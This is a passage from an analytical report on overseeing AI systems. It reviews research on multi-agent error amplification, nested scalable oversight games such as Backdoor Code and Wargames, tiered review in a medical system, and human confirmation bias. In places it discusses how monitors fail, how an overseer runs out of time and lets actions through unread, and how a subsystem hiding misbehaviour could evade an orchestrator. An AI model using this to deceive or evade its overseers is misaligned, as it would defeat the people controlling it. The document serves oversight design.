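| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

Central coordination was associated with much lower error amplification than independent work (4.4 compared with 17.2), but it did not beat a single agent on average. Results varied widely between tasks. On Finance Agent, a set of financial analysis questions, the centralised system raised the success rate from the single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, where agents craft objects in Minecraft, the independent system lowered the success rate from the single agent's 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%, and the centralised system lowered it by about half.

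Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the tasks. Three agents can examine a company's news, official filings and operations at the same time. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, so dividing the work mostly adds messages. The gains from coordination also tended to disappear once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This was their most robust finding, and it suggests that more capable models gain less from working in teams.

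#### Two meanings of error amplification

The task-level measure compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Kim and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give 1.18 for the independent system and 1.01 for the centralised one.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the records of each run. They don't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. A single agent already fails on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.87 times as often.

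The trace-level measure is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues describe it in words but give no formula. They also report that the independent agents, which never communicate, had no coordination failures but the highest amplification. The ordering of the architectures may be informative, but 4.4 is not a safe estimate of how many errors a central overseer lets through.

#### How well the study predicts performance

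Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's capability, the number of tools and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained about 36% (R² = 0.360), so the coordination measures added very little.

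Trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own in the equation, but the test was weak. The researchers used one value for each architecture across all six benchmarks, and with only five different values, it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the architectures.

The equation was better at ranking architectures than at predicting success rates. It chose the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tested three newer models on a web-browsing benchmark, the equation predicted that the hybrid system would be best for all three and was wrong each time.

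#### What the study implies for an overseer's span

In a smaller test with two Gemini models, Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven. The centralised system using Gemini 2.5 Pro showed diminishing returns beyond five. The researchers also estimated that the number of reasoning turns grows faster than the number of agents *n*:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

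This gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The paper concludes that with more than three or four agents on a fixed budget, each has too little left for its own reasoning. That limit doesn't apply directly to the shop, where every subsystem has its own processor and the overseer doesn't organise the work. The shop's limit depends on how fast the overseer can read and how many alarms the staff can check.

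The study is also weak evidence about concealed misbehaviour. Its orchestrator reduced ordinary errors, such as contradictions and forgotten information, which often show up because one agent's result conflicts with another's or with the original task. A subsystem that was hiding something could produce results that agreed with everything the orchestrator saw. The benchmarks measured whether the agents completed their tasks, not whether an orchestrator could detect deception or how often it would accuse an honest agent.

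Even for ordinary errors, the study doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the orchestrator also divided up the task and combined the results. In teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents did slightly better than the reverse for all three companies. This result is useful for assigning work, but it doesn't show that a weak overseer can judge strong subsystems.

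### A theorem about amplification

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a limit on how much a group of agents can amplify errors. In his model, *n* agents work on separate parts of a task, and each makes an error with probability *p*. The whole task fails if at least one error reaches the final result. Amplification *A* is the group's chance of failure divided by *p*. The argument has three steps:

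1. If nobody checks the agents and their errors are independent, the group fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. The group's chance of failure is therefore at most *np*, which gives *A* ≤ *n*.
3. If a central hub detects each error with probability *d*, an error gets through with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The same reasoning gives *A* ≤ *n*(1 − *d*).

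Banu illustrates this with three agents that each have a 10% error rate. Without a hub, the group fails 27.1% of the time, so *A* is 2.71, just under the limit of 3. A hub that detects half the errors reduces the failure rate to about 14.3% and *A* to 1.43, where the limit is 1.5.

The theorem is sound under its assumptions, and its limits hold even if the errors aren't independent, because the second step holds for any events. But the theorem covers only missed errors, not false alarms or mistakes the hub introduces.

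#### Why the measured 17.2 exceeds the limit

The independent systems in the scaling study had three agents, so the theorem limits their amplification to 3, far below the reported 17.2. The main reason for the mismatch is that Banu's *A* is a ratio of failure probabilities, while 17.2 is an estimate of extra work. Banu treats the reported figure as a ratio of error rates, which is how the current version of the scaling study defines task-level amplification. He also cites 180 configurations instead of 260, so he was probably using an earlier version. He warns that 17.2 is not a direct instance of his model and claims only that the ordering agrees with it.

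The theorem also assumes that an agent has the same error rate in a group as alone. In the scaling study, the agents in a team shared a fixed budget, so each had less time for the work. If an agent fails 5% of the time alone but 30% with a third of the budget, three such agents produce at least one error 65.7% of the time. That is 13 times the single agent's rate, above the theorem's limit of 3. A real failure ratio could therefore exceed *n* if joining a team makes the agents worse.

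The task-level results had to fall below the limit, because the maximum possible ratio was 1.87. A proper test would need agents that rarely fail when working alone, separate subtasks with known answers, and groups of several sizes.

#### When the overseer runs out of time

For the shop, the theorem gives a rough limit on the span. The subsystems together are no more likely to cause an uncaught error than one unchecked subsystem as long as *n*(1 − *d*) is at most 1. Since 1 − *d* is the overseer's miss rate, this means:

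largest span = 1 / miss rate

An overseer with a 5% miss rate can watch up to 20 subsystems. If it shares blind spots with them and its miss rate is really 36%, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.2, it can watch only two.

This calculation assumes that the detection rate stays constant as the span grows. Suppose instead that the overseer reviews at most 8 actions a second and the gate lets the rest through unread. With four busy subsystems, it still reads everything and detects 95% of errors. With more than four, it reads only a fraction 8/(2*n*) of the actions, so its detection rate falls to 3.8/*n*, and the limit becomes:

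*A* ≤ *n* − 3.8

The limit is 0.2 for four subsystems, 1.2 for five and 6.2 for ten. Beyond four, each new subsystem raises the limit by 1, as much as if nobody were checking that subsystem. An overseer whose error rates are low enough for 20 subsystems may therefore be too slow for five.

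## Adding levels: overseers that are themselves overseen

If one overseer misses too many errors, the designers can have something else check its work. They can do this in two ways, and the arithmetic is different for each.

The shop could use several levels of review. For example, a second overseer could check each deletion after the first, before the gate lets it through. A wrong deletion then happens only if both overseers miss it. If each misses 10% of wrong deletions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%.

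The shop could also build a sequence of overseers over time. Its engineers check a planner until they trust it, then use it to oversee a more capable one. Once that one passes, it oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, because a planner that passed when it shouldn't have would go on to judge its successors. If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed only 81% of the time. Unlike an extra level of review, which gives the shop another chance to catch an error, an extra step in the sequence adds another chance to fail, so adding one is worthwhile only if it makes each step much easier.

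### A sequence of stronger overseers

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call a sequence of such steps nested scalable oversight and try to calculate how often it would succeed. They point out that regulators already set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies. In the United States, for instance, the limit on the risk of nuclear reactor core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year.

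They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the model under oversight wins. Many pairs of models play each game, and every model receives two ratings, one for each role. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which only the difference between two players matters:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((overseen model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 1 time in 11, or 9.1%.

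A model's rating in a game depends partly on its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They describe the relationship with a curve in three parts:

1. Below a certain general ability, a model can't play the game properly, and its rating stays at a minimum.
2. Above that point, its rating rises in a straight line. The slope is the number of points it gains in the game for each point of general ability.
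3. Above a second point, more ability makes no difference. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four counts, and whoever says "21" wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings followed the curve, with some deviations among the less capable models.

#### Results in four games

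The table shows the estimated success rate of a whole sequence when the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. Each figure assumes the number of steps that works best for that game.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Vote out the one hostile player in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Identify programs with hidden harmful behaviour | 10.0% |
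| Wargames | Contain a fictional AI in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge choosing a side at random would be right half the time, whereas a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins. The success rates also generally fall as the gap in general ability grows.

Debate did seem promising in another respect, because the judges' ratings rose with their general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) doubt that this would continue on harder problems. The questions stayed equally difficult throughout, so the more capable judges may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating a debate. In the shop, a more capable planner would take on harder tasks, and the overseer would lose that advantage.

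In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the models under oversight more than it helped the overseers. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for oversight tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the model it oversees. All four games are much simpler than overseeing a working system. The models are now more than a year old, and they opposed the overseer because the researchers instructed them to.

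#### When another step helps

To calculate the success of a sequence, Engels and colleagues divide the difference in general ability into *n* equal steps and multiply the overseer's chances of winning at each one. The calculation starts from two gaps between the first overseer and the final model. The general gap is the difference in their general ability, and the task gap is the difference in their ratings for the game. If both slopes are 1, the overseer's deficit at every step is:

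deficit = (task gap − general gap) + general gap / *n*

The table works through two cases with a general gap of 400. A negative deficit means that the overseer is ahead.

| Task gap | Steps | Deficit at each step | Success at each step | Success at all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 400 | 2 | 200 | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 400 | 3 | 133 | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
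| 0 | 2 | −200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 3 | −267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |

The bracketed part of the formula is the deficit the overseer would have against a model of equal general ability. Smaller steps reduce only the rest of the formula. When the task gap is 400, the bracketed part is zero, so the overseer has less than an even chance at every step, however small the steps are. Adding steps multiplies more of these poor chances together.

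When the task gap is zero, the bracket is −400, and the overseer would beat an equally capable model about 91% of the time. Smaller steps bring the chance of success at each step closer to 91%. Going from one step to two raises that chance from 50% to 76%, which is enough to make up for having to succeed twice. Going from two to three raises it by only 6 percentage points, which isn't enough to make up for having to succeed a third time.

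A slight advantage for the overseer doesn't justify a second step either. With a general gap of 400 points, the formula implies that two steps beat one only if the overseer would win more than about 73% of games against an equally capable model. A second step never helps if the general gap is less than about 240 points.

Counterintuitively, a larger general gap can also make oversight more likely to succeed under the formula. If the task gap stays at zero and the general gap doubles to 800, the best achievable success rate rises from 57.7% to about 88%, with five steps. The final model is no better at the game than before, but it now needs much more general ability to play at that level. Models close to the overseer in ability are therefore much weaker opponents, which makes the early steps easy. More capable models aren't necessarily easier to oversee in practice, because in the four games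 a more capable final model was usually a better opponent too, or at least no worse.

#### The assumption that steps are independent

Engels and colleagues multiply the chances as if the outcome of one step did not affect the next. Their experiments covered only single steps, and they acknowledge that dependence between real steps could make errors larger or smaller.

For two steps, the correct calculation multiplies the chance that the first succeeds by the chance that the second succeeds after the first has. In the case with 76% at each step, the sequence does better than a single step only if the second step's chance of success after the first is at least 66%. It could fall below that if the first planner had a weakness that appears only when it judges other models, and the engineers' checks missed it because they tested the model as a planner.

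Dependence between the two steps can also help. If they tend to succeed in the same circumstances, the chance that both succeed could be as high as 76%. But dependence between levels of review does harm when they tend to fail in the same circumstances, as in the earlier example of repeated checks.

A company that keeps replacing its models would also have to repeat the whole sequence. If each round fails with probability *p*, and any failure is permanent, the number of rounds until the chance of having avoided failure drops to one half is:

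half-life = log(½) / log(1 − *p*)

With a 10% chance of failure, the half-life is about 6.6 rounds. At the success rate for Debate, it is about one.

No study published in 2026 appears to have run such a sequence from start to finish. The closest later work is the calibration method of Overman and Bayati, who describe formal guarantees as a relatively neglected part of scalable oversight. Their guarantee covers a series of actions under fixed overseers, but not whether a model that has passed oversight is fit to oversee the next one.

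### Levels of review in one running system

Tiered Agentic Oversight, a system for healthcare introduced in 2025, is a worked-out example of several levels of review. It imitates a hospital, where a nurse refers difficult cases to a physician and the physician refers the hardest to a specialist. It processes a case as follows:

1. One model lists the kinds of expertise the case requires, such as pharmacy or medical ethics. A router then assigns each kind to one of three tiers, depending on the complexity and risk. It can't use a higher tier without a lower one.
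2. The lowest tier assesses the case. Tier 1 has up to three agents, Tier 2 up to two and Tier 3 only one. Each agent rates the risk, states its confidence and recommends whether to escalate the case. Agents in the same tier can discuss it for up to three turns.
3. If any agent recommends escalation, or the tier as a whole does, the agents discuss the case with the next tier. That discussion decides whether the case moves up.
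4. When escalation stops, a final agent reads every opinion and decides on the risk and the recommended action. Its instructions are to weigh the opinions by tier, confidence and quality of reasoning instead of averaging them.

In the developers' tests, 85.0% of proposed escalations from Tier 1 to Tier 2 went ahead, compared with 70.1% of those from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

One agent's warning is enough to escalate a case, which should reduce misses within a tier. But if every agent in a tier considers a case harmless, no higher tier sees it. The two overseers at the start of this section both reviewed every deletion. If the shop instead escalated only flagged actions, and the second level could clear them, 10% miss rates at both levels would let 19% of wrong actions through rather than 1%. The second level would have far less to read, though, and could cancel false alarms, like the second stage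 of Claude Code's classifier. Tiered Agentic Oversight partly avoids the problem because its final agent also reads the warnings from lower tiers, but this doesn't help when no agent raised one.

#### Results on five benchmarks

The developers compared the system with single models and with other ways of combining agents. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash in every role, including the best result from any alternative on each benchmark.

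| Benchmark | What it tests | Model on its own | Best alternative | Tiered Agentic Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Red Teaming | Realistic prompts about safety, accuracy and privacy | 44.9% | 50.1% | 58.3% |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 90.5% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
| Medical Triage | Decisions that should follow a given ethical principle | 44.2% | 54.5% | 57.9% |
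| MM-SafetyBench | Unsafe health requests that include images | 62.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| MedSafetyBench | Unethical medical requests, with safety scored out of 5 | 4.74 | 4.90 | 4.88 |

Only the improvement on red teaming is clearly larger than the published margins of error, which were between 2 and 3 percentage points on the first four benchmarks. With o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the lead fell from 8.2 to 4.7 points on red teaming and from 3.4 to 1.8 on triage. The tiers may therefore add less when the underlying model is better.

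They are also slower and more expensive. A case took about 19 seconds on average, compared with under 4 for a single model, and cost about six times as much. The shop could accept this for deletions but probably not for every message to a customer.

#### Why the lowest tier matters most

When the developers removed one tier at a time, safety fell most without Tier 1 and least without Tier 3. This comparison is not quite fair, because removing Tier 1 takes away three agents and removing Tier 3 only one, but two other tests also favoured Tier 1. Giving every agent a Tier 3 role worked worse than giving every agent a Tier 1 role. Putting the most capable models in the lowest tier was nearly as safe as using them everywhere, while putting them at the top was less safe.

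This fits the escalation rule, since a mistake in the lowest tier can end the review. It also goes against the instinct to keep the best model for the hardest cases. If the shop could afford only one strong overseer, that overseer should probably read every deletion, and a weaker model or a person should review the ones it flags.

The developers also varied the number of agents on the triage benchmark. The tiered system's accuracy rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six and then fell slightly, while majority voting levelled off at about 63% after three or four. For each number of agents, they reported only the best arrangement of tiers they found, so some of the advantage could come from trying several arrangements on a small benchmark.

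#### What one level tells the next

In Tiered Agentic Oversight, agents in higher tiers read the opinions of those below, which saves work but may pass on mistakes. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could inspect the evidence and found that a false claim about an earlier screening could still change their verdicts. Such a claim could lead a judge to approve flawed work or reject correct work. In the shop, a second overseer might approve the reversed query because the first had passed it, even though it could check the login dates. The designers could withhold the first verdict until the second overseer had reached its own.

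Even accurate background material can affect a verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes an overseer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its threshold for accepting an answer. It reports that showing a model the steps behind an answer shifts the threshold even when the answer's quality stays the same. If a second level received more detail than the first, a change in its approval rate would not show whether its judgment had improved. The shop would have to measure misses and false alarms separately at each level.

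The final agent may also discard a correct warning when it combines the opinions. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examines whether medical systems leave correct warnings from a minority of agents out of their final reports, and whether they favour an opinion because of who gave it instead of the evidence in the case. The final agent in Tiered Agentic Oversight is told to take an opinion's tier into account, so it could reject a correct warning from a pharmacist in Tier 1 in favour of a mistaken opinion from a specialist in a higher tier.

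#### The study with clinicians

Six doctors worked through 20 triage scenarios. For each one, they made their own decision before reviewing the system's assessment and the case's path through the tiers. The system was right in 8 cases (40%) without their feedback and 12 (60%) with it. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own, less than the system with their feedback.

The feedback corrected four answers and introduced no new mistakes. If corrections and new mistakes had been equally likely, all four changes would have gone in the same direction one time in eight, so these 20 cases are too few to establish whether the feedback helps. The doctors agreed moderately on whether a person needed to be involved, but hardly at all on whether the system had correctly identified and dealt with the main safety risks.

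The developers also found that the final agent was usually more confident in cases the system referred for human review than in other cases. This is apparently because the system refers cases it rates as dangerous rather than those where its confidence is low. A person at the top would therefore be unlikely to see an action that every level had confidently but wrongly rated as harmless.

The system judged benchmark cases, not the actions of other AI systems in operation, and nothing in the tests depended on stopping an action in time. Its nurses, physicians and specialists were general-purpose models prompted to play these roles, so they may have shared many mistakes. They also ran without hardware isolation. The results are useful evidence about how to arrange levels of review, but the tests didn't cover those levels as part of a single-overseer architecture.

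### A person at the top

The levels have to stop somewhere, and in most designs the last overseer is a person. Recchia and colleagues studied how well people judge a model's answers when they know the model is usually right. A person who expects correct answers could be a weak check because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

#### Two experiments on confirmation bias

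In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, talked to a language model and then revised their estimates. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

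The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Reading arguments for both sides made no significant difference overall. It helped when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

The second experiment gave people much more time. It recruited 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they took these steps:

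1. They gave an initial probability for each answer.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was correct on 75% of the questions.
3. They gave a second estimate, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI.
4. They gave a final estimate.

Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

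The group with this list answered 73% correctly, and the group without it answered 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to be useful, so better suggestions might have helped. More worryingly, online research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. This happened even in a second wave of the study, which paid $15 for each correct answer.

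Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's argument. The experiment can't fully rule out another explanation, that some questions misled GPT-4 and online material misled people in the same way. To separate the two, the researchers would need to know how much the same research changes the minds of people who haven't seen GPT-4's answer. They recruited ten people who worked without AI, but this group was too small for a firm comparison. It averaged 73%, about the same as the others. Its two best members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers.

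#### Comparisons that make human review look better

Some earlier experiments gave more encouraging results, partly because they compared oversight methods with an adviser that was often wrong. In a common test, a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, either questions a single AI adviser or listens to two advisers debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several such studies in which the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with that adviser than with a debate. A real model usually argues for the answer it would have given anyway, which is right more often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any method had beaten an adviser that argues for its own answer.

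They also reanalysed an older study in which people working with a model did better than the people or the model did alone. On factual questions, the participants may have answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works while people know things that the model doesn't, but it becomes less useful as models improve. It would still help in the shop if the person knew something the overseer had no record of, such as a promise to a customer.

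No direct follow-up to the two experiments seems to have appeared in 2026, but other evidence is consistent with their findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. The report adds that the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

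#### What the person should check

In Recchia's second experiment and the clinician study, people gave their own judgement before they saw the model's. The doctors' feedback didn't make any correct answers wrong, but the freelancers still became more confident in wrong ones. Asking for an initial opinion therefore doesn't seem to be enough when the person knows little about the subject. The shop's reviewer would be better protected if they examined the query and some of the accounts before seeing the overseer's verdict. This takes longer, so the overseer would have to refer fewer cases.

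An overseer can refer fewer cases without missing more mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which sending people selected cases improved detection by about 15% over having them review everything, at the same false alarm rate of 1%. A reviewer who has to look at every action has less time for each one.

The reviewer can also rely less on the overseer's explanation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that a person should accept a model's answer only because it has passed specific checks, each with a known limit on how often it would pass a false claim. For a deletion, the reviewer could choose 20 accounts at random from the list and look up their last logins. If a fraction *f* of the listed accounts should not be there, the chance that all 20 look correct is:

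chance of missing the mistake = (1 − *f*)²⁰

If a fifth of the accounts are wrong, the reviewer would miss the problem about 1.2% of the time. If the date comparison were reversed, nearly all would be wrong, and the first lookup would probably reveal the mistake. The check is much weaker against rare errors. If only 1 account in 1,000 were wrong, the reviewer would miss the problem about 98% of the time.
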